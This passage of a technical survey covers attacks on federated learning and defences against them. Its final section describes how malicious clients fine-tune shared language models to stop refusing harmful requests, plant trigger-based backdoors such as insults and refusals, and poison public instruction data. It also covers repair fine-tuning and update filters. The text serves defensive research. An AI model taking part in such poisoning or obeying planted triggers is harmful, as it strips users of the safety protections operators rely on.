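The table compares the resources used by the two systems with those used by secure aggregation alone. The figures for *RoFL* are for the version with the random check. *RoFL* timed whole rounds on cloud servers, while *ACORN* timed only the client, on a laptop, so their computation figures are not strictly comparable.

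| Task | Weights | *RoFL*, computation | *RoFL*, bandwidth | *ACORN*, client computation | *ACORN*, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 9× | 24× | 5.5× | 1.05× |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 21× | 25× | 20.7× | 1.02× |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 273,000 | 6× | 24× | 4.6× | 1.01× |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 1.3× | 25× | 1.8× | 1.01× |

The text model has the lowest ratios for computation because its training is slow anyway, but the absolute time grows with the size of the model. For a model with a million weights, an *ACORN* client needed nearly five minutes on the laptop and about three times as long on a phone. The Cornell word predictor had ten million weights, which at the same rate would take a phone more than two hours per round, a long time even for a phone that charges overnight.

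*ACORN* has two versions. In the version that Bell and colleagues benchmarked, the server aborts if a proof fails, so one malicious client can repeatedly stop training. A more robust version identifies the cheating clients and removes their updates from the sum. It detects lies about masks by making both clients in each pair commit to their shared mask, and a mismatch shows that one of them has cheated. Two malicious clients could cover for each other, so clients must commit before they know whom they will be paired with.

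The researchers estimated, but did not measure, that with 262,144 weights and 1,000 clients, the robust version's upload is about 1.4 MB if 5% of the clients cheat or drop out, and 14 MB if a third do. Their security proof for this version assumes that the server follows the protocol.

Neither system checks how a client computed its update. An attacker can compute a backdoored update, scale it down to the permitted length and give a valid proof that it is within the limit.

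In principle, a client could prove that it had carried out the entire training program. *RoFL* accepts proofs of general statements, but Lycklama and colleagues warn that their shortcuts may not work for such proofs. Their benchmarks suggest that the shortcuts save a lot of time, since proving that 8,192 numbers were within a range took 5.5 seconds with the specialised method and 610 seconds with a general-purpose one. Training involves many more operations than a range check. Even a complete proof of training would not show that the client's data were true.

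### Recording the training run

A client can also use trusted hardware to monitor its training instead of proving mathematically that it trained correctly. The hardware is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can attest to its own code and whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Sentinel, a system of this kind designed for settings such as military drones and sensors, where an enemy may break into a client's software.

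Whoever runs the training project first adds monitoring code to the training program. During local training, the program runs in the ordinary part of the processor and reports to a recorder in the isolated part. The recorder logs two things:

- the path through the program, meaning each jump, function call and return
- the use of important variables: the loaded data, learning rate and batch size, which must not change, and the weights, gradients and loss, which may change only through the prescribed steps.

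At the end of the round, the recorder signs the log together with the update and a number that the server issued for that round. The number prevents a client from resubmitting an old report. The server compares the log with the expected path and data use, and discards the update if they differ. For instance, if malware has redirected the program to another training routine, the log will contain a jump that is not in the expected path.

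Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients training on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds. Their attacks either diverted the program to a malicious training routine or overwrote the honest update with a malicious one. In all eight backdoor tests, backdoor accuracy was 0% with Sentinel, compared with 8.4% to 70.5% with plain averaging and at least 97.8% with Krum, which keeps a single typical update.

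The zeros are weaker evidence than they look because both attacks break exactly the rules that the recorder enforces, so the server should discard every malicious update. A result of exactly zero is also odd. The CIFAR-10 models misclassified about a third of ordinary pictures, so one would expect even a clean model to give a few pictures the attacker's label by accident.

The researchers' claim that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under untargeted attacks is wrong for CIFAR-10. The median did slightly better in three of the four tests. Krum's listed accuracy was 84 to 88.5% in two of them, but that is probably a misprint, since no other method reached 70%.

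The measured overhead is low. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, recording made training 9 to 20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server needed at most about 6 milliseconds to check a report. Reports reached 119 KB for 256 training examples, and they grow with the amount of training. At that rate, a client that made five passes through 500 pictures would send more than 1 MB.

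Sentinel requires the server to trust the isolated hardware, the monitoring code and the privileged software that controls access to memory. It does not guarantee detection of attackers who take over that software or tamper with the hardware. The server also receives each client's update along with the client's report, so a designer would have to change the protocol to combine Sentinel with secure aggregation.

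Zhang and colleagues say that Sentinel mitigates data poisoning, but it protects the data only after the program has loaded them. None of their attacks poisoned the data before loading. If a client's storage already contains green cars labelled "bird", the program will load them, follow every prescribed step and produce a flawless log.

They also mention an earlier scheme that repeats part of the training inside the client's own isolated hardware. The server can't rerun the work itself, but this scheme can because the data never have to leave the device. It would also miss false labels, since the rerun would use the same ones.

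### Moving the training to the server

In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2024) write that the trusted execution environments such schemes need are not widely available on client devices. The training code also has to run inside other companies' apps, whose exact contents outsiders may be unable to reproduce. Google therefore publishes its client code for inspection but does not attest each run.

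It put the isolated hardware in its data centres instead, where the aim is to protect users from the operator. A survey of the field from 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, had already mentioned this possibility. In Eichner and colleagues' design, each phone checks the server before it sends anything:

1. The phone downloads its instructions, a list of the programs that may process its data, and an attestation from a program called the ledger, which holds the decryption keys.
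2. It checks that the ledger runs approved code on genuine hardware, and that the list of programs is acceptable. Anyone can compare the code with the published source.
3. It encrypts its contribution so that only the ledger can unlock it, and uploads it.
4. Other programs in isolated hardware ask the ledger for access. The ledger releases a key only to programs on the phone's list, and only as many times as the list allows.
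5. These programs encrypt everything they pass on. The operator sees only the final result, normally with enough noise to provide differential privacy.

*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a similar check for a system that collects statistics rather than training models. Before any data leave the device, the phone compares a fingerprint of the running program with the published one.

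How much this limits an attacker depends on what the phone uploads. In the 2024 design, a phone could still train locally and upload its update, so a compromised phone could still send a fabricated one. But a program in isolated hardware can read individual updates without showing them to the operator. A designer could therefore run Krum or another filter there and still keep the updates private, which ordinary secure aggregation doesn't allow.

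A 2025 revision of the paper adds a design in which training runs at the server. The client supplies only data, so it no longer chooses the learning rate or the number of passes, and it has no update to multiply by 100. Daly and colleagues reported in 2026 that Google now trains some Gboard models this way. Another reason to train at the server, unrelated to attackers, is that the model no longer has to fit on a phone. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) presents a prototype architecture for training large models in server hardware of this kind.

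Google has to supply the computing power that the phones used to provide, and isolated hardware adds some overhead. Eichner and colleagues offer a small operating system that is slow but easier for experts to audit, and a faster one that requires users to trust a version of Linux. Users also give up federated learning's original promise that their data never leave the phone. In return they get assurance that only approved programs can read the data.

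That assurance depends on the processor being secure. Eichner and colleagues exclude from their threat model physical tampering, processor flaws, and side channels, which let an observer infer secrets from things like timing or memory access. A data centre operator who exploited one of these might be able to read the data.

The phone's checks on the server don't show whether the phone itself is honest. Some rules also depend on the phone to enforce them. For example, the phone's own software checks a log of past contributions to ensure that it contributes only once a day. A compromised phone could ignore the log and upload false examples repeatedly, unless the server had another way to recognise it.

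Isolated hardware also makes it harder to find false data. A company that trains centrally can look through its dataset for green cars labelled "bird", but no employee can see the data inside isolated hardware, so any inspection has to be done by a program that the phones approved in advance. The ledger also deletes its keys after a set time, and after that nobody can ever read the uploads, even to investigate a backdoor.

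### Honest code and false data

Attested training and training at the server would both limit an attacker to data poisoning. The protection this gives depends on which updates false data can produce.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning, using the example of the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to x is 1 when x is larger, because raising x slightly raises the result by the same amount, and 0 when y is larger, because changing x slightly has no effect. No choice of data can produce a gradient of 50, but a client that writes its own update can send 50. The gradient of a real network combines many such functions and can take many more values, but some updates may still be impossible to produce from data.

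Running the unmodified training code therefore limits the size of a client's update whenever gradients are bounded. Suppose the one-weight model had gradients between −1 and 1, and the plan called for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Whatever data the client used, the weight could move by at most 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1, whereas model replacement required an update of 50. The attacker could get more steps by adding examples, so the server would also have to cap the amount of data per client.

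The limit disappears if the data can take any value. For example, in the earlier model that predicted wx, a client could produce any gradient by choosing a suitable value of y.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove something broader for personalised federated learning, where each user keeps a model of their own and the server maintains a global one. Training minimises

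Σ (loss of user i's model θ_i on that user's data) + Σ λ × ‖ρ − θ_i‖²

where ρ is the global model and λ sets how strongly the personal models and the global model pull on each other. In each round, a user reports the gradient of the second term, and the server uses the reports to adjust ρ. A malicious user can report false gradients or train honestly on false data.

By the theorem, the two attacks can bring ρ to essentially the same targets. If a convergent sequence of false gradients would bring ρ to a chosen target, then some dataset would bring ρ as close to that target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

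A one-weight example shows how the attacker finds the data. Nine honest users have so much data that their personal weights stay at 2.0, and the attacker wants the global weight to be 2.5. With the squared penalty above, training makes ρ the average of the personal weights, so the attacker's own weight θ must satisfy

(9 × 2.0 + θ) / 10 = 2.5

which gives θ = 7. The attacker now needs data that make honest training produce a 7. It could label a great many examples with a model whose weight is 7, until the data outweigh the pull of the global model. But with λ = 1 and the squared-error loss used earlier, a single example with x = 1 and y = 16 is enough. At θ = 7, the loss pulls the weight up with a force of 16 − 7 = 9, and the penalty pulls it down with a force of 2 × (7 − 2.5) = 9.

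Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that one example is always enough for linear regression with the squared penalty. The example becomes more extreme as the number of users N grows, with an input proportional to N and an answer proportional to N², so a basic outlier check could catch it. The attacker can avoid this by using many ordinary-sized examples instead, but the number of examples grows with N².

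They also tried the attack on handwritten digits, using a linear classifier. One attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 pictures each and wanted the global model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Both false gradients and a dataset of only 2,000 poisoned examples achieved this. The attacker made the examples by adjusting random images to lie near the classifier's boundary between labels, because such images influence the boundary most. These images wouldn't look like digits, so the poisoning attack requires a way to feed artificial images to the client.

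The false-gradient attack failed when the researchers replaced the squared penalty with the plain distance λ × ‖ρ − θ_i‖. The length of that penalty's gradient is at most λ, so each user's influence has a fixed limit, much as with norm clipping. The theorem still applies, because it establishes only that false data can achieve whatever false gradients can. If the server limits the effect of false gradients, the same limit applies to false data.

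Farhadkhani and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the max(x, y) example, because the two concern different things. Shejwalkar and colleagues ask whether data can produce a particular gradient in one step. The theorem concerns where training ends up after any number of steps, and it needs several conditions:

- Each user's loss must be convex, with a single valley.
- A user with enough data must be able to pull their personal model to any point they choose.
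- The false gradients must settle down to a fixed value, and the learning rate must stay constant.

Linear and logistic regression meet the conditions on the model, but deep networks generally don't. Swapping two units in a layer, for example, changes the list of weights without changing what the network computes, so no single set of weights fits the data best. The theory extends to the last layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed, if the attacker can create inputs that produce the internal values it needs.

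The theorem also has little bearing on model replacement, which relies on one huge update in one round. Ordinary federated learning corresponds to an infinitely large λ, which makes every client share the same model. In the toy example, raising λ from 1 to 1,000 while the honest weights stay at 2.0 would raise the label that the attacker needs from 16 to 9,007. Shejwalkar and colleagues' example is the better guide to what one poisoned client can do in one round to an ordinary keyboard model on phones. The equivalence is more relevant to recommendation systems that adapt to each user, especially simple ones.

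It also gives a lower limit on the damage that any aggregation rule must tolerate in that setting. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model stays closer to the honest average than

F/(N − F) × the largest difference between two honest users' preferred models

With one malicious user among 20, that is about 5% of the largest difference, and with 0.01% of users malicious, it is 0.01%. An attacker with very few clients can therefore be almost harmless by this measure, but a small average shift in the weights may be enough for a backdoor.

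A backdoor attacker needs only an update that teaches the model a false label, which honest training on mislabeled data provides. Lycklama and colleagues compared data poisoning with model poisoning under a norm limit of 1.5 times the median. For common inputs, such as ordinary 7s or green cars, data poisoning reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning as the number of malicious clients grew. The researchers call this difference small, which seems to understate it, but false data alone clearly retained much of the attack's strength.

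One client that took part in every round could plant a backdoor for rare inputs despite the limit. Model poisoning took 75 rounds to reach 50% backdoor accuracy on European-style handwritten 7s, and 500 rounds on Southwest Airlines planes. Data poisoning was at least roughly half as effective as model poisoning, and about equally effective when the target was pure random noise. An artificial trigger also helped, because adding a pattern of pixels turns a common picture into a rare one.

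These tests were easier for the attacker than a real attack on phones would be, because the attacker took part in every round. Lycklama and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to do this in a large system, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices. A hospital in a small consortium already takes part in every round, and it could do so while running attested, unmodified software.

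## Federated fine-tuning of language models (2024 to 2026)

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune, or adapt, a large language model that someone else has already trained on public text. For example, a group of hospitals might want a chatbot to learn from medical questions that none of them are allowed to share. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good answers. The server still can't observe local training, but clients send a different kind of update, and attackers have new goals.

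### Low-rank adapters

A model with seven billion weights is too large for most clients to retrain in full or to upload every round. They usually freeze it and train a small addition, a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Take one of the model's weight matrices, W, with m rows and n columns. The client leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices: B, with m rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and n columns. In place of W, the layer then uses

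W + BA

For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the client trains r(m + n) numbers instead of m × n, where r is the rank of the update, as Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) explain in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 32, the client trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16,777,216.

Meta's Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. Adapting two matrices of this size in each layer takes 64 × 262,144 = 16,777,216 numbers. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same total. This is 0.25% of the model's 6.7 billion weights, but more than the ten million in the Cornell word predictor. Proving that such an update is within a length limit would take well over an hour at *ACORN*'s speed on a laptop.

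Chen, Xu and colleagues expect a typical federation of this kind to have a few dozen to a few hundred members, such as companies and research laboratories. That makes it a cross-silo system, in which a malicious client may take part in every round.

Open-ended text also makes attacks harder to measure. An image classifier either labels a green car "bird" or doesn't, but a chatbot can comply with a harmful request in many ways. Researchers therefore search its answers for typical refusal phrases or use another language model to judge them. The two methods' results can differ by more than 15 percentage points on the same answers.

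### Averaging A and B separately

The server would ideally average the clients' products, since BA is what changes the model. Most systems instead average the B matrices and the A matrices separately and multiply the results. For K clients with equal weights, these are different quantities:

average of products = (1/K) × Σ B_i A_i

product of averages = (1/K × Σ B_i) × (1/K × Σ A_i)

Multiplying out the second line produces terms such as B_1 A_2, which *PreLort* (2026) calls cross-client terms. Each combines one client's B with another client's A, but *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) points out that no client trained those two matrices together.

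Suppose A and B are single numbers that both start the round at 1. One client trains both up to 1.1, and another trains both down to 0.9. Their products, 1.21 and 0.81, average 1.01, but the server averages A and B separately and multiplies the results to get 1, an error of 0.01. If the clients had moved ten times as far, to 2 and 0, the products would average 2 and the server would still get 1, so the error would be a hundred times as large. Long local training can therefore increase the error. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error also compounds from round to round.

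The server could multiply each client's A and B and average the products, but it must send out a new A and B for the next round. The average of ten products of rank 32 can have rank up to 320, and no A and B of the original size can exactly reproduce a matrix of rank above 32. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) gives this as the reason for averaging A and B separately.

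These papers focus on accuracy. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that averaging A and B separately also makes attacks easier, because each matrix can pass a server's checks while their product is harmful. In their tests with two malicious clients out of ten, the share of openly malicious answers rose from 1.4% to 6.6% for LLaMA-7B and from 3.1% to 5.1% for LLaMA-33B.

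The evidence is weak, however. LLaMA-13B's score for similarity to reference answers fell from 0.83 to 0.71 according to the paper's text, but rose from 0.77 to 0.83 according to its results table. The researchers also compared their attack only with clean training and data poisoning, so the results don't show how much separate averaging contributed. A server can also check the product, which Dong and colleagues recommend despite the extra computation.

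An adapter's rank may also affect its robustness. Outside federated learning, *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports that lower-rank adapters resisted backdoors better than higher-rank ones but were more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning. The backdoor result fits the Cornell group's view that backdoors use spare capacity. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) similarly warns that a higher rank gives attackers more directions in which to hide a malicious update.

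### Training a model to stop refusing

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* that a minority of clients can weaken refusals in the model all clients share. The malicious clients followed the normal training procedure and did not scale their updates, but they trained on poisoned data, consisting of examples in which the model complies with harmful requests.

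The experiment used Llama 2 7B and ten clients, three of them malicious. Each client held 500 examples, and the server selected three clients per round for 100 rounds. Honest clients held real chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious examples came either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from another language model.

With LMSYS-Chat and no attack, a judge model rated 66.2% of the global model's answers to harmful requests as safe. The attack lowered this to 26.0% with the BeaverTails examples and 11.4% with the generated ones. General helpfulness stayed between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 10. With 50 or 100 clients, 30% of them malicious, the share of safe answers fell from about 55% to about 10%. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 70%, but the largest fall in the tables is 55 percentage points.

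Ye and colleagues ran this experiment on the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, so honest and malicious clients were simultaneously training it to respond to harmful requests in opposite ways. Li and colleagues instead used four chat models that already refused such requests, and had clients fine-tune them on mathematical or medical questions. They report that harmful prompts succeeded up to 80% of the time after a small subset of clients trained on malicious data, so existing safety training doesn't reliably withstand this kind of attack.

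*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 attack on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. With the LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails datasets, the share of safe answers fell from 75.8% to 20.8% when 20% of clients were malicious, and to 7.7% when half were.

In all of these tests, the global model complied with harmful requests from any user, without a trigger. The damage is limited to certain inputs, as with a backdoor, but the server's operator knows what those inputs are and can test for the damage by sending the finished model a standard list of harmful requests and counting the refusals. The operator can't test for a secret trigger this way.

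*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that lies between the two. Malicious clients trained a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen subject, such as lawyers or the Democratic Party. Refusals became more common as the share of malicious clients rose, up to the 20% tested. A server that tests only for harmful answers would miss this semantic backdoor.

### Repairing the model after aggregation

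Ye and colleagues tried six filters and robust aggregation rules, including Krum and the median. None raised the share of safe answers by more than about five percentage points. They attribute this to honest and malicious updates looking alike, since both kinds of client teach the model to answer instructions directly and in detail.

The selection procedure also made filtering very hard. If the server chooses three of ten clients at random and three of the ten are malicious, about 71% of rounds include an attacker, and attackers are the majority in about 18%. Krum's guarantee requires at least five updates per round, so it could not apply to rounds with only three.

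The researchers then had the server fine-tune the combined adapter after the last round, on 1,000 examples of normal answers and safe responses to harmful requests. They took these examples from an existing dataset, from another language model, or from the model under repair. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that the judge rated as safe:

| Honest data / malicious data | No attack | Attack, plain averaging | Attack, Krum | Repair with existing data | Repair with another model's data | Repair with its own data |
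|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat / BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 44.2 | 84.2 | 72.9 |
| LMSYS-Chat / generated | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 34.3 | 83.1 | 72.7 |
| WildChat / BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 9.4 | 17.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 |
| WildChat / generated | 43.3 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 13.3 | 72.5 | 62.1 |

Data from another model worked best, and left the global model safer than it would have been without an attack. Results were less favourable on the cruder test, which looks for refusal phrases. In the first row's setting, the model scored 77.3% on that test after this repair, compared with 82.9% without an attack. Helpfulness fell by at most 0.3 points out of 10 with another model's data and at most 0.4 with the model's own.

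Li and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning reduced the success of harmful prompts to below 10% but also greatly reduced accuracy on the task the clients wanted the model to learn. Ye and colleagues saw no such loss in a small coding test, where the repaired model solved 17.7% of problems and an unattacked one solved 17.1%. The loss probably depends on how specialised the task is, so a hospital group would have to measure it on medical questions.

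This repair suits federated systems well because, like other fine-tuning by the server, it works with secure aggregation, and the server can generate the examples without any client data. But safety fine-tuning targets requests the server already recognises as harmful. The 2024 attack had no trigger, so its results don't show whether the repair would remove a hidden backdoor.

Tao and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious adapter updates before federated training began, then used it to look for malicious updates during training. With 30% of clients malicious, the share of safe answers was 14.8% under plain averaging and at most 20.6% with any of seven existing filters, but 66 to 77% with three versions of the classifier. A server can therefore tell honest and malicious updates apart if it has examples of both. A client that trains on a different kind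 of harmful data might be harder to recognise.

The most successful version in that test depends on an extra adapter that each client trains only for the server to inspect. A client that controls its own software could train this adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data.

### Backdoors with a trigger

*FedGraph* reports tests of true backdoors in three models with about seven billion weights each. Ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were malicious. Half of each malicious client's examples contained a trigger, such as a made-up word or a statement that the year was 2024, paired with the response the attacker wanted.

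Four malicious clients taught Llama 2 to insult the user when a prompt contained a trigger. The model did so in 44 to 92% of answers to prompts with the trigger, depending on the type of trigger, and in at most 3% of answers to prompts without it. Teaching it to refuse harmless requests worked about as well. Mistral 7B was more resistant and insulted the user in 7 to 38% of its answers to prompts with the trigger.

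The researchers also tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Llama 2 complied with 43 to 57% of the requests with the trigger and 40 to 47% without it. The attack mostly produced the general loss of safety that Ye's group had studied, although the first range alone would make it look like a successful backdoor.

Averaged over five types of trigger, backdoor accuracy rose from about 10% with one malicious client out of ten to 16% with two and 38% with three. In the main test of insults, which used four malicious clients, it was 68%. Chen, Xu and colleagues tried to compensate for a small number of attackers by doubling the size of malicious updates, but the global model then produced nonsense. They conclude that scaling, the basis of model replacement, is hard to use on these models.

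That conclusion needs a better test, because the models may already have been performing poorly. In a comparison of main-task performance, the model trained with plain averaging had a perplexity of about 256,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and guessing at random from the vocabulary of any of the three models would give a lower figure. Either the model had stopped working or the measurement was faulty, so it is unclear whether these backdoors spared the main task.

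*FedGraph* detects malicious updates by their similarity to one another. Clients planting the same backdoor send updates that point in nearly the same direction, while honest clients' updates vary more because their data differ. The server links clients whose updates point in similar directions, then removes those with an unusual position in the resulting network. In the insult test, this caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly removed 2.3% of honest ones, while FLAME caught 15.9% and removed about half of the honest ones. Detection fell to between 30 and 40% when there was only one malicious client, because no other client's update resembled its own. Like other filters, the method is incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation.

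In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied backdoors that don't require malicious clients. An attacker publishes poisoned examples, and honest clients unknowingly include them in their training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B on factual questions with ten clients. When poisoned examples made up a tenth of all the training data and were spread across every client, backdoor accuracy was 93 to 99.5%. Even an ordinary word such as "Firstly" worked as a trigger.

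They also varied the number of affected clients while keeping the poisoned share at a tenth of each affected client's data. Backdoor accuracy was below 1% with one affected client out of ten and above 60% with four. Krum and FreqFed, which sorts updates by their frequency patterns, kept backdoor accuracy near zero while fewer than half of the clients were affected, but failed once a majority were.

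FreqFed caught only 23% of malicious updates in *FedGraph*'s insult test, a much worse result than in Zhao, Hu and Liu's test. One likely reason is that Zhao, Hu and Liu gave all clients data from the same distribution, which makes honest updates cluster and poisoned ones easier to spot. The triggers, ranks and amounts of poisoned data also differed, so it's impossible to tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

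### Malicious shares and real deployments

Most of these results come from simulations with ten clients, of which 20 to 50% were malicious. In a federation of 50 companies, 30% would mean that 15 had turned malicious or been hacked. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered a lasting compromise of even one such organisation impractical, so this assumption is extreme. Such a high share is more plausible in an open project, where an attacker could enrol fake clients. None of these experiments tested the 0.01 to 0.1% share of malicious clients that the same group proposed for phones.

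The backdoors were weak when one member out of ten was compromised, which is the closest match to a small consortium. Their average accuracy was about 10% in one study and below 1% in the other. Neither study tested an attacker with the skill and information that Fenaux and colleagues assumed, so these figures may understate what a single determined member could do. The experiments on lost refusals that give exact client numbers start at two or three malicious clients out of ten. Most also used models with seven or eight billion weights, released in 2023 or 2024, and larger models may respond differently.

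An attacker can plant a backdoor in a large share of clients more easily by poisoning public data than by breaking into each client. If four members of a ten-member group download the same poisoned dataset, 40% of the clients carry the backdoor.
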